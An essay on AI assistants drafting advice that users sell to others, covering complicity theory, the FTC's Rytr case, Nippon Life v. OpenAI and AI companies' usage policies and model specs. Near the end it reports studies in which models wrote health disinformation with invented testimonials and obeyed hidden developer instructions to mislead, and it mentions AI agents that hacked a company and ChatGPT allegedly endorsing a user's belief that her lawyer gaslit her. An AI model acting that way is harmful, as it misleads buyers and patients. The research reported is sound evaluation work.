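A qualified person probably helps most with follow-up. A physical therapist who spoke to Zucker described trying different squats with a patient until she finds one that suits their back, knees and ankles. A runner named Michelle did well on a ChatGPT plan for a few months but stopped following it because "no one was watching". A friendly hobbyist could solve Michelle's problem, since encouraging someone doesn't require a qualification. But he couldn't do the therapist's job, even with an AI assistant's help, because neither he nor the assistant can examine the buyer.

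If a buyer of the diabetes protocol writes that they feel shaky, the seller may paste the message into an assistant and send back its reply. Important details can get lost when the buyer writes to the seller and again when the seller writes to the assistant. The buyer would do better to ask the assistant directly, and better still to treat the low blood sugar at once and call a clinician.

### A blind comparison of guides

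Researchers could settle much of this by having amateurs and professionals write guides to the same brief, some working alone and others with an AI assistant. The assistant would also write some guides from a one-line prompt. An editor would put every guide into the same format and a similar length, and specialists would mark the dangerous errors without knowing who wrote each one.

With about 60 guides in each group, 300 in all, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of dangerous guides from 30 per cent to 10. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 10 per cent to 5, it would need about 430 guides in each group. Researchers should run the comparison separately for strength plans, investing lessons and diabetes protocols, since a certificate may matter in one field and not in another.

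Volunteers could then play buyers, as they played patients in the study by Bean and colleagues. One might play a 58-year-old who takes insulin, read a protocol and say what they would do on the first morning. This would show whether buyers notice a warning and understand that it applies to them. The authors would also have to answer messages from these buyers, including one with a painful shoulder and one who feels shaky after skipping lunch.

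If guides written by amateurs with an assistant were as safe as those written by professionals with an assistant, there would be little reason to require a reviewer for written content. If the assistant wrote guides just as well from a one-line prompt, the amateurs would be adding nothing to the advice itself, and buyers would be paying mainly for presentation and encouragement. If professionals did better only at answering the messages, an assistant could help amateurs write guides but should leave the coaching to someone qualified.

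## How responsible the helper is

Suppose a buyer of the diabetes protocol passes out from low blood sugar. The seller chose to sell it and kept the money, but the assistant wrote the page that should have mentioned insulin. Askell and colleagues blame a locksmith who commits a burglary more than one who only taught the burglar to pick locks. Similarly, they consider a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments on her own initiative more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. They allow that the less culpable adviser and the lockpicking teacher may still have done something wrong.

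By this standard, an assistant answers more for what it adds on its own judgement than for what the user asks for.

### Closer to ghostwriting than to teaching

The lockpicking teacher is a good model for an assistant that explains how strength programmes work. The comparison is poor when the assistant writes all twelve weeks from a one-line prompt, because the burglar picks the lock himself, while the lifter adds only a name and a price to tables he hasn't checked. The assistant is then more like a ghostwriter. A ghostwriter can usually leave the facts of a memoir to the celebrity who lived through them, but one who writes a medical guide for a client with no medical knowledge can expect that nobody else will catch the mistakes.

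The comparison with the adviser also counts against the assistant. A client who says "invest my savings" hasn't asked for a bad fund, and the lifter who asked for a beginner programme didn't ask for deadlifts that get heavy too soon. The mistake is the assistant's own, so the higher standard for uninstructed behaviour seems to apply.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a later person's act takes over responsibility for a harm when it is free, deliberate and informed. A burglar knows he is committing burglary, but a seller who doesn't know about the danger with insulin acts freely without being informed. In the extreme case, a poisoner who fills a syringe is criminally responsible, and the nurse who unknowingly gives the injection is not. An assistant that leaves out a warning is careless at worst, but by the same reasoning it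 carries more of the blame when the seller honestly doesn't know about the danger than when the seller knows and hides it.

### Two accounts of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin set out what makes a helper complicit in someone else's wrong. Blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the helper contributed, and whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, what was going on. They multiply these factors, so even a large contribution brings no blame if the helper couldn't have known. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds to the blame, but a helper can be complicit without sharing it.

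One of Lepora and Goodin's cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Aid agencies fed the refugees although they knew that men who had led the killing controlled the camps and took some of the supplies. The agencies contributed to a wrong whose purpose they rejected. Lepora and Goodin treat that contribution as a serious moral objection to the aid, to be weighed against the lives the food saved. They don't think it settles by itself whether the agencies should have left.

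Christopher Kutz gives less weight to how much difference a helper makes. In *Complicity* (2000), he discusses the 1945 Allied bombing of Dresden, in which thousands of airmen took part. The firestorm would have been about as bad if any one of them had been absent, but Kutz still holds each accountable because each intended to do his part in destroying the city. On this view, a person who knowingly joins in a fraud can't excuse himself by pointing out that someone else would have taken his place.

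Request A involves little wrongdoing on either account. An honest hobbyist who sells an honest plan wrongs nobody, so the assistant has no wrong to be complicit in. If the assistant's tables injure someone, its fault is ordinary carelessness. This changes if the lifter says he isn't certified but asks the assistant to call him certified. The assistant would then knowingly write a lie, and Kutz wouldn't accept the excuse that the lifter could have typed the word himself. If the lifter had lied to the assistant too, it would contribute just as much but wouldn't know the claim was false.

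In request B, the assistant contributes little to the trade calls, which the trader could type without help. Suppose the trader mentions a plan to buy shares, recommend them to members and sell once the price rises. Lepora and Goodin would blame the assistant less because it contributes little to each message, though the wrong is serious. Kutz would consider it a participant in the plan if it drafted even one message.

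An accomplice usually learns about the wrong from the wrongdoer, but in Request C the seller may sincerely believe in the protocol while the assistant has the medical knowledge to see the danger. If selling the protocol carelessly is wrong, Lepora and Goodin's factors count heavily against the assistant, because it contributes a lot and should know the risk. Kutz's account applies less easily, because neither the seller nor the assistant is taking part in a plan to hurt anyone.

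### The buyer and the chat window

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind and his co-authors, describes a relationship among four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. In their account, an assistant is misaligned if it favours one party too much at another's expense. An assistant that writes false credentials favours the user over society. One that turns away the lifter because of a remote risk may favour society over the user. A developer that let its assistant write anything to keep subscribers would favour itself over society.

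The buyer is part of "society" in this scheme but has a stronger claim than the general public, because they paid for a guide on what to do with their own body or savings.

Companies build assistants in a way that makes the buyer easy to forget. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that affected people besides their main user. It notes that standard chat formats have a single "user" role and that training aims to produce good responses for that user. Most of the risks it discusses involve privacy and shared use, but sales copy raises a similar problem, because the seller can give the copy a thumbs up and the buyer it misleads can't rate it.

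### Giving others the means to deceive

Under the American consumer law doctrine of "means and instrumentalities", the FTC can act against a company that gives others the means to deceive the public, even if the company never deals with the buyers. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, which falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops it supplied knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible anyway, because the shops' customers didn't know.

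The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025) lists three situations in which the doctrine may apply.

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers. The organisers of pyramid schemes often do this.
- The product is deceptive in itself, like mislabelled art.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law against deception. In one case a clockmaker licensed its famous name to a company, learned that the company was using the name to mislead people, and did nothing.

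A separate federal rule on telemarketing forbids giving "substantial assistance" to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that they are breaking certain parts of the rule. This standard is harder to prove than "reason to know", because a helper who is only careless isn't liable. A copywriter who wrote a phone script promising coaching clients an income might be liable if the seller had told them that hardly any clients earned one. The rule wouldn't apply to the lifter's $29 download if he sells it only through a website.

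Both rules mostly concern lies told to buyers, so they bear on the sales page more than on the deadlifts.

### The case against Rytr

The FTC tried to apply the doctrine to an AI writing tool and later reversed its position. Rytr, a small company, offered templates for 43 kinds of text, including emails, blog posts and customer reviews, and charged $29 a month for unlimited use. For a review, the user entered a few keywords, chose a tone and got up to three drafts.

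In September 2024 the FTC accused the AI writing service Rytr of giving subscribers the means to deceive. The FTC said in its complaint that the reviews Rytr drafted contained "specific, often material details that have no relation to the user's input", so anyone who posted one unedited would almost certainly be posting something false. According to its announcement, the FTC also accused Rytr of an unfair practice because the service was likely to fill the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering any service dedicated to writing reviews. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two that December.

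The two dissenters objected that the FTC hadn't identified any review from Rytr that someone had posted. Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, paper and word processors, since people can also use those to lie. He cited a 1984 Supreme Court decision that allowed the sale of video recorders even though some owners used them to infringe copyright. He thought the supplier of a product with both honest and dishonest uses should be liable only if it knows or has reason to know about the dishonest use. He also thought that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write would threaten free speech.

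In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) emphasised the tool's benefits. A dog owner reviewing a shampoo might read a draft that mentions shedding, remember that the dog has been shedding more, and write a more useful review. She also argued that any lies would be the users' own, because they chose the tone and decided what to post.

But Holyoak also repeats the complaint's figures on heavy users. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and hardly anyone has an honest use for that many. These figures don't prove that anyone posted the drafts, but they would have given a company that saw them good reason to ask.

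By December 2025, Ferguson was the FTC's chairman, and he and Mark Meador voted 2–0 to set the settlement aside. They concluded that the complaint fitted none of the three situations because Rytr hadn't written deceptive marketing itself, its tool had legitimate uses, and the complaint didn't show that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using the drafts illegally. On unfairness, they found no adequate allegation of injury to consumers and thought the complaint had failed to account for the tool's benefits. They also relied on the White House's AI Action Plan, which required the FTC to review past orders that burden AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first action under that plan.

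The agency reversed its position after its leadership changed, and no court ruled on either position. The reversal left the knowledge test in place. That test matters for general assistants because users often tell them more than they told Rytr. A person who types "I have no customers yet, so write me ten five-star reviews" has stated the deception in the prompt. It is unsettled whether a company has "reason to know" what is in a chat that no employee has read.

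Holyoak's defence also depends on the user making the choices. If the lifter asks for a short biography and the assistant adds "certified" unprompted, he didn't choose that word, though he could have deleted it. The assistant's maker then looks more like Winsted Hosiery, which put the false labels on the clothes.

The order also doesn't bind the states. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) reports that every state has its own law against unfair or deceptive practices, and that most let consumers sue. Under the test it describes, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Substantial injury can include a risk to health. A buyer who takes insulin and doesn't know the protocol is dangerous can't easily avoid the harm. But the buyer would still have to show that the AI company's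 own practice caused it, and would need more evidence than the FTC had against Rytr.

### Essay mills

Legislators have been stricter with companies that write students' essays. In 2022, England made it a crime to provide such a service commercially to students or to advertise one. In Australia, people who do it for profit can go to prison for up to two years. California forbids writing a paper for money if the writer knows, or reasonably should know, that a student will submit it for academic credit.

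Under these laws, a ghostwriter can't use the defence that the student was the one who cheated. The laws also distinguish roughly between teaching and ghostwriting. A tutor may explain how to structure an essay but may not write it. The people the laws protect, including other students and future employers, are outside the transaction, just as a guide's buyers are outside the exchange between its seller and the AI assistant.

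The comparison is limited because a student who submits a bought essay breaks a rule that the work must be their own, while readers of most commercial books don't expect the named author to have written them, and ghostwriting them is legal. An essay mill also usually knows what the essay is for. Of the three requests, the closest to a bought essay is the diabetes coach's request for a book that presents the coach as an expert, since buyers pay partly for expertise the coach doesn't have. A workout plan by a self-described hobbyist involves no similar pretence.

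### Wrong advice in print

American courts have tended to protect publishers when the advice they publish injures someone. Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat. They sued the American publisher, G. P. Putnam's Sons, and lost in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in 1991. The court held that strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness, doesn't apply to the ideas in a book. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check a book's facts.

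But Putnam had not written or edited the encyclopedia. The ruling is therefore more useful to an online shop that sells the diabetes protocol than to the company whose assistant wrote it. An AI company could still argue that the protocol is a set of ideas and not a product.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A lawsuit in Chicago concerns whether an AI company is liable to someone outside the conversation. In January 2024, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life. About a year later she asked her lawyer to reopen it, and he told her she had signed away that right. According to Nippon's allegations, summarised in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), she then gave ChatGPT his messages and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT answered that he had. Nippon alleges that she then fired him and used ChatGPT to write court filings,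 one of which cited a case that didn't exist.

Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, alleging that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, helped Dela Torre abuse the courts and practised law without a licence. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) puts the number of filings at 74. Nippon stresses its allegation that ChatGPT "was aware of the settlement agreement" and drafted the motion anyway, according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

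OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use a tool to do it (RTÉ, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). It also said that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge and intent that Nippon's other claims require. Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and, Nippon alleges, knew about the chats because it monitors them. Nippon has also quoted an OpenAI report that described AI agents that hacked another company as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

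Kalish thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent, since it also praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a law library also helps people without intending anything. It's harder to accept that a system can draft a motion without using "any degree of legal knowledge or skill".

OpenAI also points out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. A lawyer interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) doubted whether such terms would be enough in court. The terms offer even less protection against people who never accepted them, such as Nippon or someone who buys a guide from one of OpenAI's users.

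The case was still pending in October 2026. If the judge accepts that software can't know or intend anything and looks no further, outsiders who are harmed will struggle to bring claims that require proof of knowledge. If the case goes ahead, Nippon could demand records showing what OpenAI knew about such chats. The judge could also decide whether writing a legal document for a user counts as practising law. In 2014, South Carolina's highest court found that the website LegalZoom wasn't practising law because it only helped customers fill in forms, but ChatGPT does much more than that. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about product liability, because OpenAI designed a system that can go from giving legal information to practising law.

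A ruling would have limited reach. Other courts needn't follow a trial judge in Illinois, and Nippon didn't sue under the state's 1917 law against corporations practising law, which Kalish considers the obvious choice. The case also differs from the three requests because Nippon, though an outsider like the buyer, never relied on anything ChatGPT wrote.

### A company's policy

Some people think it makes no sense to hold an AI assistant responsible for anything. It can't pay damages or go to prison, and nobody knows whether it understands what it does in the way that blame requires. Blaming it could also help the people behind it escape blame, as when a clerk says that the computer refused the loan.

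But someone can be responsible for what an assistant writes even if the assistant isn't to blame. A human ghostwriter decides about one client at a time, while an assistant's answer works as a policy for all similar requests, and the assistant's maker chooses that policy.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because their makers can't predict what they will do. An AI company can't predict each answer, but it can measure how often a mistake occurs. Suppose sellers request 10,000 diabetes protocols a year, and tests show that 2 per cent of the drafts leave out the insulin warning. The company can expect about 200 dangerous drafts a year. If it could easily fix the problem and doesn't, it has chosen to accept those drafts.

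The company still isn't responsible for everything a seller does. It could hardly prevent a coach from deleting the warning or lying to the assistant about having a doctor's approval. Blaming one also doesn't reduce the other's blame, so a seller who knowingly sells a false cure is just as guilty if the company's assistant wrote the sales pitch.

Compensation does have to be divided. Suppose a court awards an injured buyer $100,000 and finds the seller 80 per cent at fault and the AI company 20 per cent. In some American states the company would owe only $20,000, and the buyer would get nothing more if the seller had vanished. Where each is liable for the whole sum, the buyer could collect all $100,000 from the company. That would protect buyers from sellers who can't pay, but AI companies would in effect be insuring every seller they help, so they might turn away people like the lifter.

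## What AI companies' rules say and what their models do

An AI company could avoid that liability by refusing to help anyone sell advice, but none of the large ones has done so. Their rules let the lifter sell his programme. The rules are stricter when a seller lies or breaks the law. Anthropic's are also stricter when the advice concerns one person's health or money.

Companies set out their rules in two kinds of document. A usage policy covers what customers may do with a company's models, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. A behaviour specification describes how the model should respond. A seller can break the policy even when the model responds as it should. For example, the diabetes coach might make a reasonable request for a plain article about blood sugar, then falsely add "registered nurse" under their own name before publishing it.

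### Anthropic requires a reviewer for some advice

Anthropic's current usage policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, requires a qualified person to review any "High-risk AI Recommendation" from Claude before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the advice and remains responsible for its accuracy. Anthropic's customer must also tell the individual that AI helped produce the advice, but doesn't have to name Claude.

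Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone who has enough training or experience to judge what Claude wrote on the subject, and who holds a licence if the law requires one for the work. The definition does not require credentials that are merely customary, so a lifter with ten years' experience could review his own programme if it needed review.

One weakness of the definition is that the seller can also be the reviewer. A diabetes coach may sincerely believe that one recovery is enough experience. Nobody checks this, and the policy doesn't require the reviewer's name to appear where a buyer could look it up. Supporters of the stricter view want that name on the first page.

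The medical category includes diagnosing a condition, recommending or changing a treatment or dose, and interpreting someone's test results to plan treatment. The financial category includes a "personalized recommendation" to buy, sell or hold specific investments, and advice on a person's own taxes. Anthropic excludes wellness content, such as education on sleep, nutrition or exercise, and general information that the seller doesn't apply to an individual's circumstances.

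The review rule therefore doesn't apply to Request A, and the lifter doesn't have to mention AI on the cover. But if he uses Claude to plan a buyer's recovery from a torn ligament, he is recommending a treatment and needs a qualified reviewer.

The trader's lessons are general information too. The trade calls aren't personalised, because every member gets the same message, though they look as if they should count as high-risk. Roughly the same distinction protected Christopher Lowe's newsletter. The policy also forbids breaking the law, so a trader in Manchester who needs authorisation and lacks it would still violate the policy. The reply to the member with $8,000 and a baby due in March is clearly personalised, and an unregistered trader can't be its reviewer where the law requires advisers to register.

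The coaching in request C falls under the medical category, but the written protocol is harder to classify. It recommends a treatment by telling every reader to eat under 30 grams of carbohydrate a day, but it isn't based on any one reader's circumstances. Anthropic's exclusion for explaining "how a condition or treatment works" covers explaining why a low-carbohydrate diet lowers blood sugar, but it is a poor fit for telling diabetics to start one. The rules probably require a reviewer for the protocol, though a seller could argue in good faith that they don't.

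Other bans apply to every customer, however general the product. Nobody may use Claude to misrepresent professional credentials, write fake reviews, spread misleading health information or help sell deceptive products. Customers also may not create fake personas that mislead people about the source of content, which would rule out an invented monk with "years of practice".

Two less obvious clauses in Anthropic's policy could apply to sellers who don't lie about themselves. One forbids getting around other platforms' terms. Udemy excludes courses that are entirely AI-generated, so a trader who uploads one there and hides how it was made may be breaking Anthropic's policy as well as Udemy's. The other clause forbids submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution". It was probably written with students in mind, but read literally it might cover a lifter who puts only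 his own name on a programme Claude wrote.

Anthropic checks some customers' credentials through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which let people apply to use its models with adjusted safeguards. The policy mentions no similar programme for dietitians or investment advisers, although public registers would make their licences fairly easy to check.

### OpenAI narrows its clause

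OpenAI's rule on licensed advice now applies to people who build AI tools. The October 2025 version banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, according to *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Donelson. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, instead bans "building or offering AI tools that provide others with" such advice. It also bars customers from suggesting that the AI itself holds professional credentials.

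The change probably came with the revision OpenAI announced on 21 October 2026, the only one its changelog lists after October 2025. The entry for that revision doesn't mention the clause, but it does refer to clearer requirements for high-stakes uses. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows in its *Change record* (2026) that an update in June only removed a list of languages from the top of the page.

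Suppose a client emails the diabetes coach a week of glucose readings. The coach pastes them into ChatGPT, gets a meal plan and sends it back. If that coaching requires a licence where the client lives, this seemed to breach the 2025 wording, because the coach was providing tailored advice. Under the new wording, the coach is selling a service, and the only AI tool involved is OpenAI's own. The new clause would apply if the coach instead had a chatbot answer clients directly. The difference is small when a coach forwards every reply without reading it, since the client is then in effect getting advice directly from a chatbot.

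OpenAI still bans people from using its services for "illicit activities, goods, or services", which presumably includes selling coaching that is a crime without a licence. But a coach who has never heard of Florida's dietetics law could recognise themselves more easily in the old clause than in a general ban on illegal activity.

Location also affects which tools are acceptable. A chatbot that gives diabetics tailored diets needs a licensed professional's involvement in American states that restrict such advice, but perhaps not in Britain, where the work needs no licence. A personal-training chatbot would be acceptable in most places, since no American state licenses trainers.

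Another clause in OpenAI's rules requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine and finance, but it doesn't require the reviewer to be qualified. If the coach reads the meal plan before sending it, a human has reviewed it, even if the coach doesn't know what insulin does. Anthropic's definition is stricter on this point.

Some lawyers celebrated the 2025 version as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT, Bloomberg Government reported, but ChatGPT kept drafting contracts for anyone who asked. A usage policy binds the customer, and the model may still write things that the customer isn't supposed to use. The law firm Baker Donelson read the revisions as mainly an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability.

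### Google and Meta

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) comes closest to addressing the problem with sellers' biographies. It bans "misleading claims of expertise or capability in sensitive areas", such as health and finance, when someone makes them "in order to deceive". It also bans claiming, with the same intent, that a human alone created AI-generated content. The policy therefore doesn't require the lifter to disclose Gemini's help, but it bars him from telling buyers that he wrote every word himself to mislead them.

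The words "in order to deceive" exempt sincere people, such as a coach who truly believes that one recovery has made them an expert on diabetes. Under American consumer law, however, a claim can be deceptive whatever the seller believed. Google also reserves the right to make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

A rule may do little by itself. Google last changed its policy in December 2024, and more than a year later viewers were thanking Yang Mun for videos made with Google's software.

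Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models has the broadest and most direct clause covering human sellers. It forbids using the models for the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", including financial and medical work, whether an AI tool or a person delivers the advice. But the ban is hard for Meta to enforce, because anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computer, where Meta can't see the conversation or close an account.

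The table shows how the four policies probably apply if the seller makes no false claims, except in the row about a false certificate.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strength programme | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A: lifter falsely called "certified" | Banned | Banned as deceit | Banned if he means to deceive | Banned as deception |
| B: investing lessons | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
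| B: trade calls to all members | Banned where unlawful | Banned where unlawful | Banned where unlawful | Banned where they need a licence |
| B: reply about one member's savings | Needs a qualified reviewer | Banned where unlawful | Banned where unlawful | Banned where it needs a licence |
| C: account of own recovery | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| C: general diabetes protocol | Probably needs a qualified reviewer | Usually allowed | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |
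| C: individual coaching | Needs a qualified reviewer and disclosure of AI | Banned where unlawful | Banned where unlawful | Banned where it needs a licence |

Apart from Anthropic's review rule, these policies mostly repeat the law, so they give the buyer of a diabetes protocol little protection where anyone can legally publish one.

### What OpenAI wants the model to do

Anthropic's behaviour specification is Claude's constitution, which uses the example of a builder who won't violate safety codes. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which relies more on explicit rules. Each rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority that determines who can override it. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule. A developer who builds an app on OpenAI's models can override a developer-level rule, but an ordinary ChatGPT user can't.

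The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec had a developer-level rule called "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which Mowshowitz lists among the document's defaults in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under this rule, the model should give useful information about legal, medical and financial questions, but not the definitive advice that normally requires a licence and knowledge of the person's situation. It should keep disclaimers short and suggest a professional where that makes sense.

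The rule works well for someone who asks why their own back hurts in the morning, because the model can explain common causes and say when to see a doctor. The rule gives much less guidance about a person who wants to sell the answer. A general guide to blood sugar is information when the model writes it, but readers may treat it as a treatment once it is sold as a book with the word "protocol" on the cover. To make the book sound confident, a seller might start by cutting the phrases that keep the answer within the rule, such as "many people find" or "ask your doctor whether".

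A root-level rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) may protect the buyer better. It tells the model to avoid advice that, if wrong, "could result in immediate physical harm to an individual". OpenAI's examples involve people in the conversation, including one who smells gas and one holding a chainsaw for the first time, but the individual doesn't have to be the user. Telling a stranger on insulin to skip breakfast could also cause immediate harm, so the rule gives the model a reason not to write that page of the protocol.

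OpenAI also tells the model to refuse when a user reveals an illegal purpose, even if it would give others the same information. If the purpose is unclear, the model should usually assume good intentions and help. It should never ask users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse.

Together, these instructions mean that sellers can get more help by saying less about their plans. A trader who writes "I know I'm supposed to register, but I'm not going to" should get no help with the trade calls, but a trader who has the same plan and doesn't mention it probably would. The instructions also make it harder to follow the middle view, that the assistant should ask whether a trader has permission before drafting trade calls. Asking about registration isn't exactly asking about intent, but OpenAI's reason for its rule on asking about intent seems to apply to both. The model can avoid the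 problem by writing the lessons and explaining when trade calls require registration, without making the trader answer first.

Sellers often arrive with a finished draft and want help only with the English. The 2025 text lets the model edit or translate sensitive material that the user supplies, reasoning that a person who already has the text gains little from a cleaner copy. That holds when the danger is what the user might learn, but better English can also make a bad protocol more convincing to buyers. A diabetes protocol probably isn't "sensitive content" in OpenAI's sense, so the model could edit it without this exception. It should still tell the seller that the insulin warning is missing.

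The Model Spec leaves much of the remaining problem to other safeguards. OpenAI says its usage policies prohibit abuses such as spam and scams, which the model can't easily prevent because they depend on how people later use a text. Those violations are "primarily addressed at a system level", meaning by measures such as monitoring accounts and blocking certain requests.

### The 2026 revisions

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). That guidance should help with request C, in which the seller assumes that one person's diet will reverse other people's diabetes. A model that accepts this premise will write a misleading book, even if it words each sentence carefully.

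OpenAI released the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wrote that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The company reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes attending to the circumstances of people affected by the work and following relevant professional norms. Harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

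Buyers are among the people affected, so this language covers them more clearly than a rule about answering the user's own medical questions does. Professional norms are harder to apply because the model could follow those of several professions. The norms of a medical writer, who is expected to check doses and sources, clearly fit the diabetes protocol best, but a seller who asks for "a bestselling e-book" encourages the model to write like a marketer.

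Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The older rules are therefore a reasonable guide to OpenAI's current approach, though individual rules may have changed. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Requests B and C are difficult cases because each contains a lawful product, a doubtful one and a seller who may mean well.

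He describes OpenAI's position on human control as warning people about a mistake but letting them make it. That suits a lifter who trains alone, but if a lifter sells training advice, a warning to him doesn't reach his buyers.

### The reply, the account or the court

A company can try to protect buyers when the model replies, or later by watching for accounts that misuse the model. It can also leave the problem to regulators and courts, and the information available is different in each case.

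The model has access to the draft and whatever the seller has admitted when it replies. It can detect that the deadlifts are too heavy, or that a seller who has just said he has no certificate wants to be called certified. It usually can't detect whether the seller has published thirty other guides under thirty names.

The company can look for that pattern across an account. One biography for a "Dr. Helen Marsh" may be honest, or part of a novel. If the same customer has also written sales pages for nineteen other doctors, the company has reason to investigate. Anthropic says that if customers break its rules, it can warn them, limit their use or close their accounts. OpenAI also monitors use and lets people appeal.

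A careless monitoring system would harm honest sellers. Suppose people write a million guides a month with an assistant, and 1 per cent are deceptive. A detector catches 90 per cent of the deceptive guides and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It flags 9,000 deceptive guides and 19,800 honest ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged sellers have done nothing wrong. Closing their accounts automatically would be much worse than declining to write one false word in a biography. Human reviewers could sort the flags, but they would need to read 28,800 guides a month.

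Courts and regulators can learn what happened to the buyers and where the money went. A regulator can discover that the trader sold each share an hour after recommending it, information that may never reach the model or the AI company. But regulators mostly pursue large businesses, and they recovered only a small share of buyers' money in the cases described earlier.

OpenAI's division of labour makes sense for scams but works badly for honest mistakes. Account monitoring is meant to catch people who break rules, and a well-meaning coach who forgets the insulin warning may have broken none. A court might hear about the mistake, but only after someone has collapsed. The best chance to catch it is when the model writes or edits the page, and the model can fix it then by adding one paragraph.

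A model can refuse to write credentials that the seller admits are false, and account monitoring can catch some of the false credentials that sellers don't admit to. For trading tips, the law matters more than refusals or monitoring, because only later records will show who profited.

### What tests have found

Companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI has said that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to Newsroom America. Researchers have tested how models behave, but mostly with requests that differ from A, B and C.

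Two benchmarks from 2024 included requests for professional advice among those a model might need to refuse. SORRY-Bench, by Tinghao Xie and colleagues, sorted unsafe requests into 44 categories, with ten basic prompts in each. Five categories covered potentially unqualified advice, including medical, financial and legal advice. Almost all the models tested gave legal advice, though Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was a notable exception.

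AIR-Bench 2024, by Yi Zeng and colleagues, took its categories from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. Its 5,694 prompts covered 314 kinds of risk, and one group concerned advice in heavily regulated industries.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old and companies no longer agree that refusing is the right response to an ordinary medical or legal question. Both benchmarks were also designed to judge how a model handles a request, not to measure what happens to someone who buys the answer from the user.

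An experiment by Bradley Menz and colleagues, published in the BMJ in 2024, comes closer to a dishonest version of request C. They asked assistants for blog posts claiming that an alkaline diet cures cancer or that sunscreen causes skin cancer, with made-up testimonials from patients and doctors. ChatGPT, Google's Bard and a chatbot running Llama 2 refused only 7 of 150 requests. Claude 2 refused all 130 it received.

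Microsoft's Copilot used GPT-4, as ChatGPT did, but at first it refused to write the posts. The safeguards around a model can therefore matter as much as the model. When the researchers returned 12 weeks later, Copilot did write such posts, so safeguards can also weaken without any announcement.

In a 2025 study, Natansh Modi and colleagues tested what happens when a developer sets up a health chatbot to mislead people. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer health questions incorrectly and in a confident, scientific tone. Four of the models answered all 20 questions this way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8. OpenAI's new clause on AI tools addresses this kind of product, though a usage policy is unlikely to deter a dishonest developer.

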